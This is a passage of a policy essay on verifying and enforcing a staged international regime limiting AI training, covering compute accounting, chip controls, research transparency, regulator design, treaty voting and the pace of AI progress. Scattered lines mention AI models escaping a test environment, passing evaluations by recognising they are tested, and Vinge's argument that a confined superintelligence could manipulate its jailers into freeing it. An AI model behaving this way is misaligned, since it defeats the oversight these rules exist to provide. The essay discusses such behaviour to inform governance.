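They describe a kind of bookkeeping instead, in which the operator logs what every chip does, inspectors verify the log, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a violation. The share of hours that must be accounted for depends on the ceiling. A site with 100,000 H100s has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. A training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's ceiling, takes about 280,000 of them at full speed, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.6% of the hours to rule out a single run above it. If unexplained hours could add up over a year, they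 would have to account for 99.97%. With a ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP, accounting for about 61% of each month's hours would rule out a run that started and finished within that month.

Larsen and Dean hope to limit the error in companies' disclosures to 6%, but an error of that size would leave room for 15 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a month at this one site.

Inspectors could check the log by rerunning a random sample of jobs and seeing whether the results match. Suppose that 0.39% of the entries are false, enough to conceal one such run in a month, and that rerunning a job always exposes a false entry. Inspectors who checked about 770 entries would then have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If each entry covered one chip for an hour, this would take only about 770 chip-hours out of 72 million.

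Finding somewhere to run the checks is the hard part. The jobs contain a company's code and data, and perhaps a government's secrets, so neither country would run them on the other's machines. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both countries have verified. It would run the checks on private data without showing the data to the inspectors. Special-purpose devices in ordinary data centres would supply the evidence.

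A cheaper method limits what the chips can do. During a large training run, chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data about how to adjust the model, whereas a chip running a trained model for users only has to send out text. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a model together. Inspectors would need access to the building but not to any code, and the equipment would need only minor changes.

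This works better with a high ceiling. A group of 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in about three months, so under MIRI's treaty the groups would have to be smaller, or inspectors would have to check each one more often than every three months.

More ambitious designs attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could take snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared job, and control the chip's connections to other chips. An enclosure would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

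| Method | Readiness | What the other country learns |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | In use | Size and location of large sites |
| Inspectors who count chips | Could start at once | Number of chips and layout of the building |
| Chips that report their location | Need better protection against tampering | The general area |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing equipment | Layout of the building, but no code |
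| Running logged jobs again | Needs a data centre that both countries trust | Ideally, only whether the log is true |
| Secure processors beside the chips | Need further development and testing | Ideally, only whether the job is allowed |

Those two years have passed, and nobody has a finished system. In August, Perrigo (2026) described the engineers working on this technology as a small group in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*. On December 1, David (in Somerville) (2026), who stresses that he is not an expert, wrote in his overview, *Recent work on AI workload verification*, that the tools were still not ready to deploy. He thinks a treaty that paused training today would probably require countries to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. With better tools, countries could switch the data centres back on.

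Countries can check fairly easily that a large data centre is using no power, so the lack of monitoring technology is less of an obstacle to a halt than it first appears. It does make a halt much more expensive, because countries need the new equipment if they want data centres to keep serving customers. Plan A needs the equipment even more, because its companies would resume training new models within about a year.

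Harack and colleagues judge that countries could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today, but could after five years of serious effort. Plan A allows one to two years for its equipment. The estimates are closer than they seem, because Harack and colleagues also say that "a few years" might be enough, and they deliberately make the problem hard by assuming that developers can train a large model across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the treaty covers even secret work by armies and spy agencies. A first version of the verification system, for large commercial data centres, could come sooner. But a government that plans on one year and needs five would have to keep its data centres switched off for a very long time or accept an agreement it can't verify.

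Military AI is the least promising case for verification. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of work, countries could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent, because the weapons move around and no army wants a rival to examine them. A staged regime can leave weapons to other agreements, but it can't leave out military data centres, because they could train a forbidden model as well as civilian ones could.

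Inspectors at a gate also have to know that they are testing the right model. A chip can have a protected area that runs only code both sides have approved, without showing either side the other's data. Nvidia already sells chips with a version of this. Inspectors could use the protected area to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company trained or now sells. Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined government. The protected area also can't make up for a bad test, such as one that a model passes only because it recognises that it is being tested.

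### Privacy and ordinary computers

Several critics of Plan A compared its chip rules to an Orwellian dystopia. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* replies that the rules are more like American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Factories, large customers and data centres would have to register and accept inspections, and anyone who resold chips would need permission. Alexander guesses that this would raise chip prices by a few percent and take the industry from an average level of regulation to one of the highest. He points out that the Trump administration started requiring chipmakers to check their customers' identities in January 2026, and that few people noticed.

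This is convincing about the present. An H100 costs about $40,000, so the rules would not affect anyone's laptop or phone. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, and no government could organise that in secret.

The comparison with Xanax factories is less convincing for a regime that lasts for decades. Plan A concedes that if production of consumer devices were heading for about twice today's level, governments might have to limit it with tradable permits or have manufacturers redesign the chips so that they can't train AI. At current growth rates, production would reach that level in the mid-2030s. If algorithms also became much more efficient, a small share of the world's laptops might be enough to train AI, and the comparison would no longer work.

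Some of the drawbacks would come earlier. After 2030, Plan A would ban training new open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Alexander calls this a real loss of freedom, though he thinks rising costs and security fears might end such models anyway. Each government would eventually be able to halt the chips in the other's data centres. For a country whose hospitals and banks depended on AI, that would be a much larger concession than letting inspectors in.

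Monitoring chips does not require reading people's conversations. Plan A would let consumer services keep no record of what their users ask, at least for models behind the frontier. Companies would have to log riskier work, such as research that could help someone engineer a pandemic. Ordinary users could end up with more privacy than they have now, since OpenAI staff, as Alexander notes, already review some alarming conversations and debate whether to tell the police.

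### Finding out what researchers are discovering

A new algorithm needs no factory and may fit on a page, so inspectors have to rely much more on people. MIRI's treaty would enforce its research limits mainly through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and Thiergart think both are likely to work, because other fields have long used them and insiders can check almost any kind of claim, including claims about chips and models.

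If 10,000 people have the skills to do the restricted research, interviewing each of them twice a year means 20,000 interviews. Fifty inspectors could do this if each held two interviews a day for 200 days a year. Regular interviews also protect informants better than a telephone hotline, because everyone is interviewed, so meeting an inspector doesn't look suspicious.

Financial rewards can encourage people to report wrongdoing. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that their information leads to. Wasil and colleagues describe a 2016 case in which three people revealed that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' funds. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the three received $83 million.

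An engineer who revealed a secret government project to a foreign power would take a far greater risk, especially in China. Whistleblowers would therefore probably give China more confidence about American companies than they would give the United States about Chinese ones. Interviews will also reveal less as AI systems do more of the research, because fewer people will know what is going on. Scher and Thiergart suggest training AI systems to refuse to help anyone break an international agreement. They think this is probably feasible for current systems after a few years of work, but may be as hard as alignment for much more capable ones.

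The AI Futures Project would rather make the research public. Under what it calls total research transparency, anyone could see nearly everything a company's own researchers can see, including code, model designs and experimental results. Members of the public could also buy computing time and run their own experiments on the latest models. Companies would keep the model weights secret, even from their own researchers, along with customers' data and a few other sensitive things.

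This would make a regulator's job much easier. Planned Obsolescence, a blog by a METR employee, describes the outside evaluation for METR's report on the risks from leading AI companies. The evaluators had to justify each question in advance by linking it to a specific risk, which ruled out requests like "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and press officers reviewed the companies' answers. For months, only a few people at METR could discuss all the evidence, and one employee who was testing a company's defences spent three weeks hiding what he knew from his own manager. A friend of the blogger compared the process to checking a building's security by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors, when an inspector needs the blueprints.

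If the research were public, outsiders could look for problems nobody had thought to ask about. They could also check claims they now have to take on trust, such as the statements by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta that their models don't reason in neuralese. Rival companies would have the skill and the motive to report a violation. A company would also gain much less from developing a dangerous method, because its competitors would see it immediately.

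The companies would lose some of their most valuable secrets, and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. Planned Obsolescence calls the idea "a very tall order" and predicts that governments will settle for outside auditors with more limited access. That seems likely, at least for a first stage, because no American government has yet made its companies show all their research to its own regulators, let alone to the Chinese public.

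Publication would also help a covert project. In Plan A's scenario, companies and nonprofits worldwide quickly notice the Chinese work on AI that keeps learning, as the AI Futures Project intends. Anyone with hidden chips would notice it too and could use the method despite the ban.

Plan A gives very rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak to outsiders under total transparency and two stricter arrangements. With total transparency, about 67% would leak. If researchers worked inside a secure site and only approved reports came out, about 47% would still leak, because researchers would remember what they had learned when they went home. Governments could reduce the leak to about 14% only by keeping researchers on site and cutting off their communications. If these guesses are even roughly right, a secure site that let researchers go home would give up most of the benefits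 of openness and prevent less than a third of the leaks.

The designers prefer publication because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects, and they would reduce the danger by limiting how many new algorithms anyone develops. Much of what leaked might be of little use to a small project. One commenter in the AI Futures Project's launch discussion estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing power. The other 10% would be the most dangerous to publish because it would help people with few chips.

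Because a regulator can't take back a published algorithm, it would be safer to start by publishing only safety tests, training records and accounts of what went wrong. These help outsiders judge a model without telling them how to build a better one. Inspectors from both countries could then review new algorithms before release and hold back any that would work on a few hundred chips, though either government could still use the withheld algorithms in secret.

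## Setting up a regulator and its power to change the rules

Inspectors who find a forbidden training run need someone with the authority to stop it. A regulator for a staged regime would need six powers:

- **Licensing.** Nobody may train or run a system above a certain size without permission.
- **Information.** Developers must report training runs, test results and accidents.
- **Inspection.** Officials can enter data centres and laboratories and test models themselves.
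- **Stopping a training run.** The order takes effect at once, and the developer can appeal afterwards.
- **Revising limits.** The regulator can move a ceiling without a new statute or treaty.
- **Penalties.** Breaking the rules costs a developer more than keeping them.

No existing body has all six. The US Commerce Department licenses exports of advanced chips, but not training runs. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites but has no authority over AI. The European Commission probably comes closest. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require a company to withdraw one from the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. It can also change the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But the Act sets no ceiling, and it does not cover a model that a company keeps for its own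 research outside Europe.

### What current law provides

Three American states have laws on frontier AI: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three follow the same template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must report serious incidents and publish how they manage severe risks. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a leading developer would find it hard to avoid them.

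| Law or proposal | What it provides | What it lacks as a stage regulator |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks and incident reports | Licences, inspections, a ceiling and any power to stop a run |
| New York's RAISE Act | Similar duties, and an oversight office in the state's financial regulator | Licences, a ceiling and any power to stop a run |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar duties, and yearly independent audits from 2028 | The same powers; the developer also hires its own auditor |
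| Britain's proposed Manchester Compact | Human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks | Agreement from other countries, and any limit on what developers may build |

The penalties are small. In Illinois, only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audit rule covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The largest first fine would be about 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company just above that threshold, and a far smaller share for the leading developers.

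These laws are also hard to update. California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is part of the statute, so only the legislature can change it, though state officials can recommend a different number. SB 27, the bill to slow automated research, would give a California agency more freedom to set limits.

Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact on November 30, 2026, and wants the G20 to agree to it during Britain's presidency in 2027. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) lists its proposed contents. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, so for now its AI Security Institute can test models but can't block their release. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*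 (2026) reports the institute's warning that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems. That is a good argument for a body that can refuse permission, but the G20 is badly suited to create one. It has no inspectors or courts, and according to the G20 Research Group, members only voluntarily support the goals of its existing AI Prosperity Compact, such as training workers for AI jobs.

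### A national licensing agency

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes turning national AI safety institutes into independent regulators. They would issue three licences:

- **A training licence** for any model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer has to show how it would reduce the risks and shut the system down.
- **A compute licence** for data centres and cloud companies that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, which takes about 100 H100s. They have to track their hardware and know who their customers are.
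- **An application licence** for anyone building on a licensed model. Approval is automatic unless the changes make the model significantly more capable.

The numbers are consistent, since a data centre just too small to need a compute licence would take more than three years at full speed to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

Some prohibitions would apply to models of any size. Nobody could build superintelligence, a system without a safety case, a system able to escape its designated environment, or AI that improves other AI. The regulator could revoke a violator's licences, delete its systems and pursue criminal charges. Under such rules, OpenAI could have lost its licence in July 2026, when two of its models broke out of a test environment. The ban on AI improving AI would be much harder to apply, because the regulator would have to either forbid the way leading developers now work or write a very large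 exemption.

An AI Safety Board, advised by a group of scientists, would set the thresholds and could order a shutdown. ControlAI does not specify how the Board would vote, who would appoint its members or who would hear appeals. A statute would have to settle these questions.

A national agency can act without another country's consent, and domestic courts and police can enforce its orders. But its authority ends at the border. Foreign developers could continue their work, people in other countries would have no say over risks that affect them, and domestic companies would have a reason to train their models abroad. A national agency would work best in the United States, where many of the leading developers are.

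### A council of two

Under MIRI's draft treaty, the Executive Council can act only if both the United States and China agree, and either country can veto the technical body's decisions. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, serves a four-year term, can serve a second, and loses the job if the council withdraws its support.

For a training run between the two thresholds (10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP), an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to be present and approve it in writing. If monitoring then revealed worrying behaviour, the technical body could order a pause.

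The double veto is useful for decisions about raising a ceiling, because disagreement leaves the ceiling where it is. It is much less useful for catching cheats, because a challenge inspection also needs both members' approval, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centres. Either could presumably also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries to rely heavily on their own intelligence agencies. Their draft also lets any member act on credible evidence of a dangerous project, starting with sanctions and, as a last resort, using sabotage or air strikes. The council would review such action for compliance with the treaty but would not have to approve it first. The council might therefore have little to do in a serious dispute between the two members.

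Countries other than the two council members would have to obey rules they had no vote on. They could send recommendations, but only the council members could amend the treaty. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips but might not be able to sign the treaty, so Scher and colleagues suggest that it accept the rules through a separate declaration, as it does with nuclear inspections.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would give more countries a vote. Its council has 15 seats. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold five, and all the parties elect countries to the other ten. Most decisions need a simple majority. If the Director-General lowers a threshold in an emergency, the council has 24 hours to seek consensus on keeping the change, and then it votes. Ten members make a quorum, so six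 votes could be enough.

Under this rule, a country could not block an inspection of its own sites. The United States and China could also lose a vote about their most valuable industry, so it is hard to imagine either one signing. A possible compromise would let them keep their vetoes over raising a limit but not over inspections.

### Domestic rules, then an agency and control of chips

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes four institutions that would grow out of existing ones:

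1. **Domestic regulation.** Companies begin by notifying the government of large training runs. The duty gradually becomes a risk assessment and then, perhaps, a need for approval. In the same way, reports on data centres lead to inspections, and sharing test results leads to a decision on whether the company may release the model.
2. **An international agency.** It develops common safeguards and checks that national regulators apply them. It also promotes research and shares the benefits of AI.
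3. **A chip agreement.** Only countries whose regulation the agency has certified may import advanced chips.
4. **A joint project.** The United States, its allies and private companies start with a pilot, train frontier models together and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Agreements with adversaries come last.

In this sequence, a national regulator judges each training run, the agency judges the regulator, and access to chips depends on the result. Loss of that access is a penalty the agency can impose without an army. The penalty is strong because so few companies make chips and the equipment for them. Belfield counts one to three suppliers at many steps of chip production, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each type of controlled nuclear equipment.

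The gradual approach is also easier to start than a treaty, because each new duty extends one that companies already have. But a country without the money or staff to build a regulator would lose access to chips through no fault of its developers. China would face an American-led project and a chip embargo for years before anyone offered it an agreement. That would give it a strong reason to make its own chips, and the agency's main penalty would weaken as China succeeded.

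Belfield's plan isn't really a staged regime, because its joint project is meant to build frontier AI with no capability ceiling. Belfield expects compute thresholds to rise over time so that they cover only a few systems, but a threshold meant to hold capability constant has to fall as algorithms improve. A staged regime could still adopt the plan's domestic steps and its link between inspections and chips. The joint project would fit only a late stage, after governments had agreed that building more capable systems was safe enough.

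### Changing a limit without a new statute

A legislature can let a regulator change the numbers in a law while keeping control of the law's purpose. In the United States, an agency usually publishes a proposed rule, takes public comments and then issues the final version. Courts can overturn a rule that goes beyond the agency's authority, and since 2024 they have stopped deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear statutes. Congress should therefore state explicitly that an AI regulator may lower a compute threshold, and by how much, rather than rely on a general duty to protect the public.

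The European Commission can change its threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within three months. Either can extend that period by another three months. The power lasts five years at a time and renews automatically unless one of them objects. This seems a good model for technical limits, because politicians can stop a change but don't have to find time to pass it.

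Scheduled reviews make governments revisit the rules, but don't make them change anything. Under MIRI's draft AI treaty, all parties would meet for a conference every three years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has had a review every five years since 1975, and its members have never amended it. A review of an AI treaty would be more useful if the technical body had to propose a limit for governments to accept or reject.

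An expiry date pushes legislators to decide, but if they don't, the result depends on what expires. The American ban on assault weapons expired in 2004 because Congress did not renew it, and the weapons became legal again. A capability ceiling with an expiry date could end the same way. If developers' licences expired every two years instead, the ceiling would stay in place even if legislators did nothing, and each company would have to meet the current limits to get a new licence.

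### How the Montreal Protocol tightens its limits

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a procedure that binds every member to a new limit without fresh ratification. Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* gives the rule for these changes, which the treaty calls adjustments:

1. Expert panels assess the science.
2. The secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before they meet.
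3. The parties try to reach consensus. If they fail, they can vote as a last resort. The proposal needs two-thirds of the parties present and voting, including a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others.
4. The adjustment takes effect six months after the parties receive formal notice of it, unless they choose another date. It binds even those that voted against it.

Suppose 150 countries vote, 110 of them developing. A proposal needs 100 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the other 40, so neither group can impose a limit on the other. The original treaty instead required votes from countries that accounted for at least half of all consumption of the chemicals, which gave the largest users more power.

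An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol takes more than a year to go from proposal to effect. The parties adopted one set on December 7, 1995, and it took effect on August 5, 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Another set, adopted in November 1992, took effect on September 22, 1993, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. Including the six months' notice before adoption, the process took about 14 to 16 months.

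The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, in 1990, 1992, 1995, 1997, 1999, 2007 and 2018. The parties made adjustments most often in the first decade, when the science and the substitutes for the chemicals were changing quickly.

Adding a new kind of chemical to the Montreal Protocol takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties agreed on the Kigali Amendment, which covers a group of powerful greenhouse gases. By November 2025, 169 of the 198 parties had ratified it, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025).

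An AI treaty could use adjustments to change its compute threshold, the number of chips people may keep outside monitored sites and the list of approved training methods. But if the treaty limited only training, a later limit on how companies run models would probably need an amendment. The first version should therefore include every kind of limit governments might need, even if some start too high to affect anyone.

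Copying the voting rule would be difficult. If one of the two groups were the countries that build frontier AI, and its only members were the United States and China, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto, as in MIRI's draft. Weighting votes by computing power would be worse for China. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much as China, so it could probably block any change alone, and China could not.

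The ozone treaty also addressed an easier problem. It covered specific chemicals, and the companies that made them could earn money from substitutes, whereas an AI developer has nothing similar to sell in place of a more capable model. The parties have always adopted adjustments by consensus, so nobody knows whether a great power would obey a limit it had voted against.

Almost all the pressure on the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, has been to make its limits stricter. A staged AI regime also has to relax its limits, and relaxing one by mistake could be impossible to undo. It would make sense to let a two-thirds vote tighten a limit but require consensus to relax one. The Montreal Protocol also lets any country adopt stricter rules than the treaty requires, and national AI regulators should have the same freedom.

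### Staff and money

An AI regulator would have to hire from a very small group of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Hiring 100 researchers would mean recruiting 2% of the total, in competition with some of the richest employers in the world.

If an AI regulator can't hire technical experts, it will depend on companies to explain their own systems. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and its officials did not fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people. An AI regulator could pay more than the normal civil-service rate and borrow researchers from universities. It should also have enough computing power and staff to repeat the most important safety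 tests itself, even if companies do the routine ones.

Running a procedure for changing limits is cheap. The Montreal Protocol's trust fund has a budget of $5.9 million for 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Helping developing countries comply costs about 40 times as much per year. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for this purpose over three years. An AI treaty could use similar payments, or access to computing power, to win over countries that have no seat on the council.

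Neither kind of spending guarantees good monitoring. Measurements of the atmosphere show thousands of tonnes more of one greenhouse gas, HFC-23, than countries' reports account for. At the same November meeting, the parties discussed new monitoring stations but could not agree on how to run them. An AI treaty with an excellent procedure for lowering its ceiling would also be poorly monitored if governments did not pay for inspectors.

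Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China would provide the whole regular budget, so either could cripple the technical body by withholding its share. A levy on licensed computing power would be safer, especially if the regulator received the money whether it approved or refused applications. But the levy would give the regulator a reason to want more data centres, so someone else should set the rate several years in advance.

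### Capture by industry

Companies can influence a regulator before it exists. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July 2026, he blamed the lack of a federal law on members of Congress who were "captive to special interests", the Daily Herald reported.

AI companies can also hire the people who made the rules. Former British prime minister Rishi Sunak, whose government founded the country's AI safety institute, became a senior adviser to Anthropic. ACOBA, the committee that reviewed such appointments, considered the information and influence he could offer the company in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, and set conditions that included a limit on the role. Officials who hope for a job at an AI company have a reason not to annoy one, though Sunak's appointment doesn't show that he did Anthropic any favours in office. A regulator could make senior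 staff wait a year or two before joining a company they had supervised, and pay them during that time.

Auditors face the same temptation when the developer chooses and pays them, as it will in Illinois. The regulator could instead assign the auditor and bill the developer.

Capture can also result from giving a regulator two conflicting jobs. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, partly because critics thought it put promotion ahead of safety. Belfield's international agency would have a similar double role. CAISI, the centre that several American bills would turn into a regulator, belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main job is to help American business. It would be better to move CAISI to an independent agency once it could refuse licences.

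### Keeping the regulator's own power in check

A regulator with all six powers could stop any leading AI project in the country and learn most of its secrets. A government could use the regulator to punish a company that criticised the president, or to protect a friendly company from competitors. The danger grows if the regulator also controls powerful models, as a government-backed joint project would, because officials who can use the most capable AI in the world have much more to gain from abusing their position than officials who can only refuse permission.

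Scher and colleagues accept that tracking researchers and chips could help an authoritarian government, but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave one to ten people in control of it. This is a strong reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade someone who thinks it is far away, since that person would see new powers for the state and no comparable danger from the companies.

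The draft includes some useful restrictions. Inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from a training site, and governments don't get access to models that others have trained unless the owner agrees.

ControlAI would let one Board set the thresholds and order shutdowns. A national legislature could instead divide the work between the Board, which would set thresholds, a separate office, which would grant licences, and a court, which would hear appeals. Board members would serve long, staggered terms so that a new president could not replace them all at once.

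Dividing power slows decisions, and delay matters more for some decisions than for others. A single official could have the authority to stop a training run for 30 days, because a mistaken stop costs a company money and a court can reverse it. Raising a ceiling should require several bodies to agree, because no court could undo the result if the new system escaped.

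## Whether regulators can keep pace with AI capability

A regulator could have all the powers it needs and still fail, because AI might improve faster than officials can write rules, run tests or work out what a company has built. For many people this is reason enough to reject a staged regime. They are usually making at least one of four claims:

- Governments write rules too slowly.
- Regulators can't understand the systems they oversee.
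- Competition defeats any attempt at restraint.
- Human institutions can't keep authority over systems far more capable than people.

A government could solve one of these problems and still have the others. Faster lawmaking, for example, would not help officials understand a developer's safety case.

### Older versions of the argument

The complaint that regulation is too slow is older than modern AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. While a technology is young, governments can easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so many people depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he recommended choosing technologies and policies that people can correct when they turn out to be mistaken. A gate between stages of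 regulation is meant to allow such corrections.

Regulatory lag is the delay between a change in technology and rules that fit it. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and other legal scholars call it the pacing problem. In a 2011 book, Marchant gave two causes: many laws are written as if technology stood still, and legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. A staged regime deals with the first cause by planning for change, but it would still depend on the same slow institutions.

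The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, that every advance in automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a law against superhuman AI would only ensure that somebody else built it first. He also doubted that people could keep such an AI confined. He reasoned that a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers could surely, in what felt to the prisoner like a few years, come up with advice that seemed helpful to them and also set the prisoner free.

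### How long lawmaking takes

The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of slow lawmaking. The European Commission proposed it on April 21, 2021, negotiators reached a political agreement in December 2023, and the Act became law in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025, a little over 51 months after the proposal. The Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later.

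The 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations. The delay looks shorter if it is measured from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made the omission hard to ignore. The rules began to apply 32 months later, and the Act deliberately gave companies the last 12 of those months to prepare.

International talks can take far longer. After 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026, to start developing rules for autonomous weapons. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The conference works by consensus, so one unwilling military power can delay an agreement.

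Governments can also act quickly. China published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect that August. Italy's data protection authority acted even sooner after ChatGPT's release because it didn't need a new law. In March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month while it made changes. In 2019, American aviation officials grounded the Boeing 737 MAX three days after its second crash.

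Even rival powers sometimes reach agreements quickly. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958 without reaching a treaty. In July 1963, nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed on the Partial Test Ban Treaty in under two weeks, and it took effect that October.

In most of these quick cases, either an official already had the power to act or only a few parties had to agree. A staged regime can set up both conditions in advance, but not the fear among leaders that probably explains much of the speed in 1963.

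Regulators who issue a rule quickly may still be slow to correct it. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and the rule took effect within weeks. About a month after the announcement, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, a chip with a connection speed just below the new limit. Officials didn't close this gap until October 2023. Developers would engineer around a capability ceiling in the same way, so the time a regulator takes to correct a rule matters at least as much as the time a legislature takes to pass one.

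Some apparent regulatory lag is a choice. Williams complains in *Putting the regulatory brakes on the AI superintelligence race* that no government has a coherent framework for AI that can improve itself. But the Trump administration doesn't want to slow AI companies down, and faster procedures wouldn't change that.

### How fast AI improves

The most widely cited measure of AI progress is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which an AI should succeed half the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score the results. The horizon refers to human working time, and AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a professional's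 daily work, because METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who know little about the project, and most real jobs are messier than the tests.

In METR's original data, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found that it has doubled every 131 days since 2023, a little over four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the latest update, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), on November 20. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts the doubling time before the update at four months and reports that some capabilities have continued to grow exponentially.

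If a rule takes L months and the horizon doubles every d months, the horizon grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) while people wait for the rule. The AI Act's 51.4 months allow 7.3 doublings at the older rate and almost 13 at the newer one:

| Rule | Months from proposal to effect | Growth in task length if it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | 4 | 1.5 times | 2 times |
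| California's SB 53 | 12 | 3.3 times | 8 times |
| An adjustment to the Montreal Protocol | 15 | 4.4 times | 13 times |
| New York's RAISE Act | 22 | 9 times | 45 times |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | 51.4 | 160 times | 7,400 times |

A 7,400-fold increase in the length of tasks an AI can complete would take it from one-hour tasks to tasks that occupy a person for more than three and a half working years, but it wouldn't make the AI 7,400 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

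The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But over a period as long as the AI Act's, even a 10% change in the doubling time makes the figures in the last row of the table too uncertain to plan around. With a doubling time of 4.4 months instead of 4, the growth factor falls from 7,400 to about 3,300, and with 3.6 months it rises to about 20,000.

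The Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale, gives less dramatic numbers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate the best score would rise about 60 points over the AI Act's 51 months, three times the gap between those two models' scores. In November Epoch AI reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend.

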